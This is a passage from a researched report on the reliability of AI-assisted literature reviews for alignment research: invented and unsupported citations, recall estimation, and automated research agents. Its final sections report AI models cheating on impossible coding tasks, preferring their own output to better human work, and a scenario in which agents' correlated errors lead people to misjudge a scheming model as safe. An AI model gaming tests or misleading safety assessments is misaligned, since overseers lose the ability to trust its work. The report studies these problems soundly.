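A claim repeated across papers can also look like independent agreement. The paper that first described the Spanish plume defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several later articles called the plume itself moist, and one AI synthesis repeated their mistake. If ten alignment papers cite the same experiment on one model, a system that counts papers will count that experiment as ten pieces of evidence.

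The way LLMs cite may also hide disagreement. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares citation sentences written by people and LLMs in the same contexts. The LLMs were less critical of the work they cited and more likely to support a point with a highly cited paper. The study does not establish the cause but suggests a link to sycophancy, the tendency of models to be agreeable. Failed replications are especially vulnerable to both tendencies because they are critical by nature and often have fewer citations than the original studies.

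It is safer to ask an AI assistant for the results on each side, with the model and setting for each result, than to ask what researchers agree on. Two papers that seem to conflict may have tested different models.

### Invented references

A model that writes a reference from memory produces a likely title and likely authors without checking that the work exists. In chatbot tests between 2023 and 2025, 19.9% to 91.4% of generated references were invented. Search has made this much rarer, because the system can copy a reference from a real record. In the Spanish plume test, there were no invented works in the five scored searches or the three syntheses. But in another search, NotebookLM named one nonexistent article, with an unrelated paper's identifier.

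Some systems don't search the literature, and authors don't always check the references they produce. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references among the 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They first compared each title with Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1%. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove references to non-academic sources and correct badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched for the rest on Google Scholar.

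Some real references still had no match because of formatting errors or gaps in the indexes. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched rate from before LLMs became common as a baseline and counted only the increase above it as invented references. The rates and monthly numbers below are for August 2025.

| Collection | Main subjects | Share of references invented | Invented references that month |
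|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued until December, these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The rates were markedly higher in the social sciences and computer science than in other fields, so 0.39% may be too low for alignment papers on arXiv. The comparison between fields is rough, however, because the social science papers came from SSRN, and Zhao and colleagues obtained SSRN's reference lists in a different way.

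The method estimates the total number of invented references but does not establish that any particular reference is invented. It misses references that combine a real title with false authors, which lowers the estimate. The estimate could be too high if authors now cite more works that the indexes lack. Alignment papers often cite forum posts, for example, and a post that the filter for non-academic sources missed would look like an invented paper.

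In a second audit, published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues found only 4,046 fabricated references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). Zhao and colleagues estimated twice that number in the same collection for a single month.

Much of the gap must come from differences in method. Topaz and colleagues could check only references with a DOI or PubMed number, and they counted a reference as fabricated only if the identifier led to a different work and the title was missing from the major databases, so their figure is best read as a minimum. Both audits found a steep rise in fabricated references. In the *Lancet* study, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

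Estimates for machine learning conferences also vary. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan by GPTZero, an AI detection company, that found 100 invented references in 53 of 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 (about 1%). People confirmed that each reference was invented. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Russinovich and colleagues in which about 5% of 2025 papers from NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that were probably invented. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) gives a lower bound of about 300 papers with invented references at language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025.

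Restricting a review to peer-reviewed work removes few invented references. When Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Most affected papers contain only a few, so readers can't avoid the problem by discarding obviously careless work.

Invented references also mislead anyone following citations. They often name real, prominent researchers, and some now appear on Google Scholar because other papers cite them. An entry there doesn't prove that the work exists, so a researcher should open the paper itself.

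### Real references that don't support the claim

A system with search can cite real papers, but it may still read them carelessly or attach a claim to the wrong one. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 LLMs write cited reports, then checked separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the claim |
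|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages could easily trust a report in which half the claims lack support.

The support figures may be too low. An LLM judge marked a claim as unsupported whenever it was uncertain. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, whether or not the writer had meant it to cover them all. These choices could lower every model's score, but they don't explain why the models differ so much.

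More searching made the citations less reliable. With a limit of two searches or other tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, they supported 17% and 58%, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, which fits what Hirsch and colleagues found about combining several pages. But longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. In either case, running a long search and then summarizing each paper separately is probably safer than asking for the whole report at once.

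Hirsch and colleagues used a stricter measure that also penalises claims with no citation. Of the claims that needed a citation, 58.7% had adequate support in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented statistic to a real page. But its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a common measure of overall quality, so a high quality score is weak evidence that the citations are sound.

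A report can be wrong even if every page it cites supports its statements. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) explains that the citation score in DeepResearch Bench, a widely used test of long reports, measures only whether the cited page supports the statement, not whether the page is reliable or the statement is true. A sentence that accurately repeats and cites a mistaken blog post would pass.

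Most of these reports were about general topics. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) is closer to an alignment review because systems must write the related work section of a recent arXiv paper. It scores retrieval, synthesis and citation support separately. Running the same test on alignment papers alone would be straightforward.

### How well do automatic checkers work?

Several free tools look up a document's references in scholarly databases. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. Thirty-three of the references were invented or had errors such as the wrong authors or a broken DOI. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

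| Checker | Problem references flagged | Sound references accepted | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 52% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 61% | 51% |
| HalRef | 73% | 25% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 72% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. On a list of 40 sound references, it would raise about 20 false alarms. About a third of the references in this test had a problem. If only one in a hundred did, about 2% of Hallucinator's flags would be correct.

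Badalova and Mayr trace many of the errors to gaps in the databases and to references that the tools extracted badly from PDFs. Clean reference files might therefore give better results. But the database gaps would probably affect alignment reviews more, because forum posts and company web pages are often missing from the indexes these tools use.

The false alarms also cast some doubt on the 5% figure for NeurIPS and USENIX Security, since Russinovich developed RefChecker. The doubt is limited, because calling a reference "probably invented" should take stronger evidence than flagging a mismatch. An advantage of GPTZero's lower figure is that people confirmed every case.

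None of these tools checks whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. LLM judges can try to do this, but Hirsch and colleagues' judge disagreed with people on about a quarter of sentences. Wu and colleagues trained a small model to predict from a chatbot's explanation whether the chatbot's answer was wrong. The small model was right 96% of the time, but they tested it only on the kinds of tasks it was trained on.

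Researchers can check the claims that matter most by using software and reading the source themselves. Al Kalbani and colleagues had each tool give a word-for-word quotation and page number for every article, then used a script to search the PDFs for the quotations. This catches altered text well, but a person still has to read the surrounding page. For example, one of NotebookLM's quotations was a real sentence about the right article, but it came from a reviewer's comment on the manuscript.

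## Estimating what a finished review has missed

Checking quotations and references can reveal errors in what a review reports, but not which papers it left out. A researcher has no list of the missing papers to count, but can still estimate how many there are and at which stage of the review most of them were lost.

### How losses multiply

Suppose 1,000 relevant works exist and a review passes them through four stages. The percentages are invented, but none of them looks alarming.

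| Stage | Share that survives | Works left |
|---|---|---|
| The index contains the work | 80% | 800 |
| The search returns it | 80% | 640 |
| Screening keeps it | 95% | 608 |
| Classification gives it the right label | 90% | 547 |

The review ends with 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 55%, of the relevant works.

Each percentage applies only to the works that remained after the previous stage. The search returned 80% of the 800 works in the index, which is 64% of all 1,000. Multiplying that 64% by the index's 80% coverage would count the index's gaps twice and give 512 works instead of 640.

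A stage's recall can also change when an earlier stage improves. A steerability paper that never mentions alignment is hard to find and probably hard to screen. A poor search misses most such papers, so the screen receives mainly easy ones. A better search would pass on more of the hard papers, and the screen's recall might fall even though the screen hadn't changed. Multiplying recall figures from separate studies therefore gives only a rough estimate of overall recall.

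The product is still useful for deciding where to focus effort. In this example, perfect screening would raise the total from 55% to only 58%, whereas raising search recall from 80% to 95% would raise it to 65%. At the search recall of about 20% that the best agent achieved on INSPIRE, the same chain would keep only 14% of the relevant works. The product describes only one route into the review, so following citations or searching forums separately can recover some of the rest.

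The common checks cover different parts of the chain:

| Check | Missing from the index | Missed by the search | Wrongly rejected in screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for known papers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing two searches | Only if their indexes differ | Yes, unless both miss the same works | No |
| Sampling rejected records | No | No | Yes |
| Using a stopping rule | No | No | Only papers left unread |
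| Adding a second model and reading disagreements | No | No | Only where the models differ |

### Looking for known papers

The simplest check is to list some relevant papers before the search begins and count how many reach the finished review. If 18 of 20 do, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. Even if all 20 do, true recall could be as low as 86%.

This check covers every stage and can also show where a paper was lost. The researcher looks for each missing paper in the index, then in the raw search results, then among the rejected records. If most of the missing papers were never in the index, rewriting the screening prompt won't recover them.

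People mostly know famous papers, though, and these are the easiest to find. Most indexes have them, and many later papers cite them. Other authors adopt their vocabulary, so obvious queries match them. An LLM may even name a famous paper from its training data when the search didn't find it.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 relevant works are well known, and the review finds 98% of those but only 50% of the other 800. Its recall is about 60%, but a test using only well-known papers would give an estimate of 98%.

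A better list includes recent preprints, forum posts and papers that use unusual terms. These could come from a colleague's notes or the references of a new paper, as long as nobody used the same source to build the review. Reporting the result for each kind of work separately also helps, since a combined figure depends on how many of each the researcher listed. Papers used to write the queries or as starting points for snowballing don't belong on the list.

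### Comparing two searches

Reviewers can estimate how many papers they missed by comparing two searches, without a list of known papers. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one search finds 120 relevant works, another finds 100, and 75 are in both. The second search found 75 of the first search's 120 works, or 62.5%. If it finds the same share of all relevant works, its 100 works are 62.5% of the total, which must be 160. In general,

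estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = (120 × 100) / 75 = 160.

Together the searches found 120 + 100 − 75 = 145 different works, so their combined recall is about 145 / 160, or 91%. Allowing for chance variation in the overlap, the total is between about 149 and 171, which gives a recall of 85% to 97%.

That range assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a work found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. Literature searches are rarely independent. Suppose another 40 relevant works are forum posts that neither index contains. The counts would still be 120, 100 and 75, and the estimate would still be 160, but the true total would be 200 and the recall 72.5%. Comparing Elicit with Undermind would have this problem, because both use Semantic Scholar. Two LLM agents that generate the same synonyms would also have it, even if they searched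 different indexes.

The estimate can also be too high. If one search covers only conference papers and the other only forum posts, they will find almost none of the same documents, and the estimated total will be very large. Unmatched duplicates also inflate the estimate, because a paper that appears under a different title in each search is counted as two papers.

The software engineering replication by Wohlin and colleagues included 43 papers, the original review included 33, and 20 were in both. The formula gives a total of about 71, of which the two reviews together found 56, or 79%. But the replication's broader inclusion criteria explain some of the papers that only one review contained, so the true total under either team's criteria is probably lower.

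For alignment, a reasonable pair of searches might be a Boolean search of conference papers and preprints, and a snowballing search that starts from different papers and also follows links in forum posts. Both would still miss some of the same papers, so reviewers would be safer treating the estimated total as a minimum when the searches cover similar sources.

### Sampling the rejected records

A random sample of the rejected records can be used to estimate how many relevant ones the screen wrongly rejected. In the 10,000-record example, the tool kept 190 relevant records and rejected 8,830 records. Suppose a person reads 300 of the rejected records, chosen at random, and finds nothing relevant.

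If a share p of the rejected records were relevant, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence up to 1% of the rejected records could be relevant. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the sample size.) That would be about 88 missed papers, and recall could be as low as

190 / (190 + 88) = 68%.

The tool in the example actually missed only ten papers. A sample of 300 records would contain none of them about 71% of the time, but the person couldn't tell from such a clean sample whether the tool had missed ten papers or 80. To show with 95% confidence that recall was at least 95%, the person would need a clean sample of about 2,100 records, nearly a quarter of the pile. A sample that large would probably include two or three of the missed papers, so it wouldn't be clean.

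Zabaleta and Lin checked 500 rejected records, and the results suggest that the screen missed about 147 papers. The 95% interval for this estimate is similarly wide, from about 18 to 530, so recall could have been anywhere from 77% to 99%.

Reading the rejected records that the model was least sure about will usually uncover more missed papers than reading a random sample of the same size. This helps improve a review but gives a poor estimate of recall, because those records don't represent the rest. A team with time to read 600 records could read 300 of the least certain and 300 chosen at random, then estimate recall from the random ones.

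### When to stop reading

Active learning saves reading only if the reviewer stops before the end of the ranking. A common rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, argue against this rule. They cite a test that ran the ranking 100 times on several sets of records and stopped after 50 exclusions in a row. The most common amount of work saved was zero, and the 5th percentile of recall was as low as 53%, meaning that about one run in twenty found 53% or less of the relevant records.

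A run of 50 irrelevant records is weak evidence because it can easily happen by chance. If 1% of the next records are relevant, a person will see 50 irrelevant ones in a row about 60% of the time. A longer run would be safer, but the right length depends on how many relevant records remain, which is what the person is trying to find out.

Callaghan and colleagues recommend rules that let the reviewer choose a target recall and then calculate the confidence that the review has reached it. In one such rule, a hypothesis test, the reviewer assumes that recall is still below the target, calculates how likely the latest results would be in that case, and can stop once that probability is below, say, 5%. The calculation that required 2,100 clean records is such a test. Other rules listed in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) estimate how many relevant records remain,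 for example by fitting a curve to the rate at which they appear along the ranking.

These stopping rules always require more reading than the minimum, because the reviewer has to keep going to establish that little remains. Published estimates of the reading saved often leave out this extra reading. A test might report that a ranking reached 95% recall after 40% of the records, but the testers could identify that point only because they already had labels for every record.

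Some newer stopping rules depend on whether the review's conclusion is likely to change. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, tested two on reviews of diagnostic test accuracy. Both substantially reduced the reading, and in most cases the conclusions were consistent with all the available evidence. This approach makes sense when a review combines many studies into one estimate, but it is much less suitable for checking whether an alignment idea is new, since one unread paper could reverse the answer.

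LLM screening makes early stopping less important, because a model can cheaply judge every record. But an agentic search still has to stop at some point, and stopping when the model judges the search complete or when the budget runs out gives the user no confidence level for recall.

Even a sound stopping rule covers only the records the search retrieved, and it works only if the reader labels them correctly. Callaghan and colleagues warn that reviewers who can't stop early may narrow their search to make the reading manageable, which lowers recall by an unknown amount. Reading part of a broad search's results and estimating what was missed may therefore be better than reading every result of a narrow one.

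### Adding a second model

A second model can screen the same records, and a person can read those on which the two models disagree. Suppose the second model is as accurate as the tool in the 10,000-record example and its errors are independent. It would keep nine or ten of the ten relevant papers the first tool rejected, along with about 880 irrelevant ones. It would also reject about 890 of the records the first tool kept. The person would read these roughly 1,780 records and recover nearly all the missing papers.

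If the models share eight of those ten errors, the person would recover only two. The models would also agree more often, which could make the result look more reliable. The earlier screening tests suggest that models share many errors. The human check in *Whose Safety?* had the same limitation because it covered only disagreements. A random sample of the records that both models rejected would help reveal shared errors, though the sample-size problem above would still apply.

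Disagreements between a model and a person can also reveal the person's mistakes, so Callaghan and colleagues suggest having a second person label these records. This won't help if both people and the model misread a criterion in the same way. In an alignment review, for example, all three might reject steerability papers because the written definition of alignment doesn't mention steerability.

### Guidance for systematic reviews

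The most detailed guidance comes from organisations that publish systematic reviews, chiefly in medicine. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. It allows reviewers to use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour, and requires human oversight and full reporting of any AI that makes or suggests judgements.

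The RAISE recommendations explain how to meet these conditions. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair distinguish verification from validation. A person verifies an output, such as a drafted paragraph or a translated search query, by checking it. Reviewers validate a tool by measuring whether it performs well enough on their own review, which RAISE recommends when AI screens papers. They could do this with the labelled random sample suggested earlier for screening.

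RAISE is stricter about search. In the February 2026 version of its table, which Cochrane reproduces, agentic tools such as Undermind and Elicit are acceptable for getting a sense of the literature but "should not be used as part of any formal evidence retrieval". Their low recall in the medical tests supports this. For alignment, the advice seems too strict if it rules out agents altogether, because a database search will miss most forum posts. But *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide by Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, interprets RAISE as also allowing AI search to supplement a traditional search. That would suit alignment well.

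Callaghan and colleagues report that version 6.4 of Cochrane's handbook did not recommend stopping screening early. In a passage that Nested Knowledge quotes, the RAISE guidance describes the stopping criteria for ranked screening as "largely overconfident".

Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, writes that reviewers have no agreed threshold for how much recall is enough. Cochrane had to choose its own for CESAR, a study that tests AI tools on about 15 review updates. It will stop using a screening tool in the study if the tool's measured recall falls below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for recall falls below 95%.

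The second condition is weak when there are few relevant papers. A tool that finds 90 of 100 has an interval from about 82% to 95.1%, so it could stay in the study. A tool that finds 900 of 1,000 has the same recall but an upper limit of about 92%, so it would be dropped. These rules are reasonable for deciding when to drop a tool, but staying in the study doesn't show that a tool has 95% recall. Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 submissions as the first two tools and planned to have results in late 2026.

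On reporting, Flemyng gives a template that asks for:

- the tool's name, version, developer and date of use
- what the reviewers used it for, including any settings or customisation
- how people checked or overrode its output
- how the reviewers validated it for this review
- its known limitations

Callaghan and colleagues suggest also reporting the target recall and the confidence of having reached it, preferably for several targets. For example, after the clean sample of 300, a reviewer could report 95% confidence that screening recall was at least 68%, and 80% confidence that it was at least 80%. They note that the PRISMA reporting guideline covers details of automation tools but not the reasons for stopping.

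Alignment researchers don't have to follow any of this, and a full medical protocol would be excessive for an afternoon's search. But the reporting items take only a few minutes to write down, and without them a reader can't tell whether "we found no earlier work" rests on one query or several weeks of searching.

### The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025

The 2025 Shallow Review is a useful case because the team describes its methods and failures in unusual detail. According to *Methodology*, the team gathered arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts under "AI". It added links from several newsletters and reading lists, conference pages and a year of Twitter. Using this range of sources reduces the risk that the review's contents depend on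 a single index or search term.

The collection came to about 3,300 candidate links. The team set up an LLM to filter out irrelevant links conservatively and assign the rest to research agendas, but found that this process "had systematic omissions". It then reclassified all the remaining links by hand. This manual pass could correct wrong labels and remove irrelevant links, but it couldn't restore relevant papers that the filter had rejected. Some of those papers may have been among the many links the team added by hand.

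The finished review has about 800 links, though one passage in the account gives 700. The team doesn't estimate how many relevant links the filter removed, but it published the 3,300 candidates, so someone else could. If the review excludes about 2,500 of them, and a random sample of 300 exclusions contains no relevant links, then at most about 25 links were wrongly excluded. Recall among the collected links would then be at least 97%. A sample of the same size with the same result gave a minimum of only 68% in the 10,000-record example, because there were 46 times as many rejected records as relevant ones kept, compared with about three times as many here.

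That calculation wouldn't cover work missing from the 3,300 candidates. To find such work, the team asked ten friends in AI safety to review a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts closest to their expertise. Where it had found no public work on an agenda that year, it usually asked the people involved whether it had missed something. This resembles a known-paper test, but is better in one respect, because researchers know their own obscure papers as well as their famous ones. The team still warns that a paper or researcher's absence from the review is not strong evidence of irrelevance, and that its coverage of critiques is probably severely lacking.

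Expert review did not catch every error in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, listed three outputs whose links led to real work but whose titles didn't exist. It also listed an invented critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with a placeholder instead of a web address. In a comment after publication, a reader who referred to the outputs as "our work" supplied the correct titles and suspected that LLM-generated text had slipped through review.

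Arb Research answered a separate question about AI assistance by saying that "the review was written entirely by us" and pointing to its notes on LLM use. According to those notes, LLMs extracted details such as titles from web pages, filtered and classified links, and helped with the final formatting. The team gave them one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. The invented titles could have come from extraction or formatting even if people wrote all the prose, but this is a guess, as the notes don't explain the error.

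The team has since put the three real titles in the post and on the website's page, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, and removed the invented critique. An ordinary link checker would probably have flagged the critique but missed the three wrong titles, because their links worked. Comparing each listed title with the title on the linked page would have caught those too, and a script could do this for all 800 links.

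The reader didn't know how many other entries had the same problem. Four bad items out of about 800 links is 0.5%, but that counts only the errors in one entry, which someone familiar with AE Studio's work happened to read. Such a reader can spot invented titles. If the LLM filter had removed AE Studio's three papers instead, the entry would have been shorter, and only someone who already knew the papers could have noticed they were missing.

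## Literature errors in automated alignment research

The Shallow Review team could ask 50 researchers to look for gaps in its draft. In automated alignment research, where AI agents do a large share of the work, one agent may write a literature summary and another may start an experiment based on it minutes later, before any person has read it. An error in the summary can then affect the agents' next steps as well as people's beliefs about the field.

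### Where research agents use literature

Suppose a team of agents is studying lie detectors, programs meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model is lying. The agents use earlier papers at five points, and the damage from an error depends on where it happens.

| Step | Missed paper | Misclassified paper | Misstated paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | The agents work on a problem that somebody has already solved | Work filed under another topic makes the problem look neglected | A narrow success makes the problem look solved |
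| Checking novelty | An old idea passes as new | The closest earlier paper never reaches the comparison | An overly broad description makes a new idea look old |
| Designing an experiment | The agents repeat a known mistake or leave out the best existing method | They use a test of honest errors to measure lying | They copy the wrong settings |
| Interpreting results | A lucky result looks solid because a failed replication is missing | Results about honest errors seem to support a claim about lying | They compare their result with a wrong figure |
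| Assembling a safety assessment | Evidence against the claim is missing | Evidence about a different property supports the claim | A result from one setting supports a claim about all settings |

Errors in the first steps mostly waste time and computing power, and a later experiment may expose them. No experiment follows the safety assessment, so an error there can directly affect a decision to deploy a model.

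*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that carries out the first four steps. Its agents look for training methods that reduce a specific failure, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small model. Four "librarian" agents first search the web and write a shared survey of earlier methods. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then read the survey, search the web again, propose methods and test them on benchmarks. They proposed 1,601 methods in all.

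The survey seems to help. With it, the best method for sycophancy closed 29.4% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20.7% without it. But each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the difference.

All five agents read the same survey, so an error in it can reach all of them. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one approach from a 2023 paper, and on power seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant literature.

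Some of the similarity may come from the model itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine Claude agents in parallel on another alignment problem. Agents that chose their own directions soon concentrated on a few, such as having a model learn from its own answers. When the researchers gave each agent a different broad direction, the agents improved faster and scored higher as a group. Chen and colleagues tried something similar with ideas written by people and saw no gain, so it is unclear how much the similarity hurts. Still, five such agents choosing the same method is much weaker evidence for that method than five independent choices would be.

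Agents also seem to lean on existing ideas in other research work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that agents may be unreliable reviewers of each other's summaries.

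The test is small and doesn't focus on literature. The October round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Models are also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65% in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% a month later.

Another Epoch AI test required a new idea. Agents had to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best reached 15% of that technique's gains, as Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

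### Checking whether an idea is new

Novelty checks are especially vulnerable to the vocabulary problem described earlier. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. To check an idea's novelty, it searches Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds and reads up to ten results per round. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the AI Scientist two ideas for making recommendation software use less energy and had it generate ten more. It labelled all 12 as novel. At least four were already known, including micro-batching, an established technique for training on small groups of examples.

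Unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain all of these failures. One of the supplied ideas was e-fold cross-validation, a way to estimate a model's accuracy with less computation. The system wrote a paper about it without citing existing papers that use that exact name, even though Semantic Scholar lists them. Its experiment also made the method look better than the standard one, because the system never reran the latter for comparison. Beel and colleagues call this outcome impossible, since the method can only save energy. An agent that had read the earlier papers might have recognised the result as a mistake.

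That test covered one topic and used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, ran a larger audit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in nearly every check. They used an LLM to disguise 95 published papers as 380 new proposals. They gave each check a proposal and up to 20 papers, including the original, then repeated the test without the original. They also tested 400 AI-generated ideas, each with at least one contribution that researchers later published.

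| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected, original supplied | Disguised papers rejected, original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 95% | 31% | 39% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own check | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

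The first AI Scientist accepted all 12 ideas in the earlier test but rejected every disguised paper here. This time it used a stronger model, and the researchers had supplied the original, so it didn't have to search for it.

The middle column shows what happens when a search misses the original paper. Liu and colleagues count acceptance as correct there because the idea is new compared with the papers supplied. But a real agent whose search missed the original would see the same papers and probably make the same decision. CoI-Agent's check, one of the best in the table, would accept 92% of the copies, so a better judge can't make up for a poor search.

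Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested the search and the judgement separately. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 papers as proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when it received the original, but only 51.3% when it had to search Semantic Scholar. If search was the only difference, it found the original about 58% of the time (51.3 / 88.8). With a search like that, CoI-Agent's check would catch about

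0.58 × 97% + 0.42 × 8% ≈ 60%

of the copies, instead of 97%.

Gupta and Pruthi also asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 36% copied an earlier method or borrowed heavily from a few papers. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed this for 24% of the documents. One proposal described a "resonance graph" that matched what an earlier paper called a weighted adjacency matrix. Experts in a previous study had reviewed that proposal for novelty without noticing the match.

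The study doesn't show that AI systems copy more than people do, because the experts read no human-written proposals for comparison. They were also told to presume plagiarism, which may have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, a source paper's author lowered the expert's score by at least two points on a five-point scale. The 24% figure accounts for those corrections, but it describes models from 2024.

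Novelty checks can also reject good ideas. The first AI Scientist rejected 52% of the ideas that were later published, and Si and colleagues' filter rejected almost everything. Some of these rejections may have been fair, since an LLM chose the ideas and an idea qualified if just one of its contributions appeared later. Still, an alignment team that used such a check would probably lose useful ideas without knowing it.

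Part of the problem is that these checks judge a whole proposal at once, although most research combines old and new parts. ClaimNov splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier papers before judging whether the proposal is new. When an LLM added one established contribution to each of 100 new proposals, ClaimNov still rated 91 of them as new, while CoI-Agent rated 76 as new. For an alignment project, a list showing which claims are new and which papers contain the others would be more useful than a single verdict. The list would still depend on the search for earlier papers, which Liu and colleagues barely tested.

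### Hard-to-check tasks and correlated evidence

Literature errors matter most when agents help decide whether an AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

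In their scenario, each generation of agents helps to study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Making this estimate involves tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding what an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one, or combining many results that could all be wrong for the same reason.

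People face these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' errors would be harder to notice:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be those that people overlook.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.
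- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make related errors.
- They can produce so much research that reviewers hurry and can't trace how the results depend on each other.
- Some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

In most fields, later experiments expose literature errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because an error may become apparent only after someone has deployed a misaligned system.

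The argument is plausible, but it is mostly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues cite errors by current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but they don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in agents' research than in people's. They don't discuss literature search either. Applying their argument to literature reviews therefore requires some additional steps:

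| Step in the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| Some research tasks have no clear test of success, and people judge them badly | Bowkis and colleagues |
| Deciding which papers matter, and what they show, is often such a task | Inference |
| The errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers overlook | Bowkis and colleagues |
| Missing papers are often among those errors | Inference |
| Agents with the same weights and training data make related errors | Bowkis and colleagues |
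| Summaries by one model therefore tend to contain the same misreadings | Inference |
| Treating related results as independent makes a safety assessment overconfident | Bowkis and colleagues |

The first inference is close to a point made by Bowkis and colleagues, who note that an agent could select a few key papers to reduce the evidence to be combined, but that people would then have to trust its choice. Disagreements over what counts as safety research also suggest that relevance is hard to judge.

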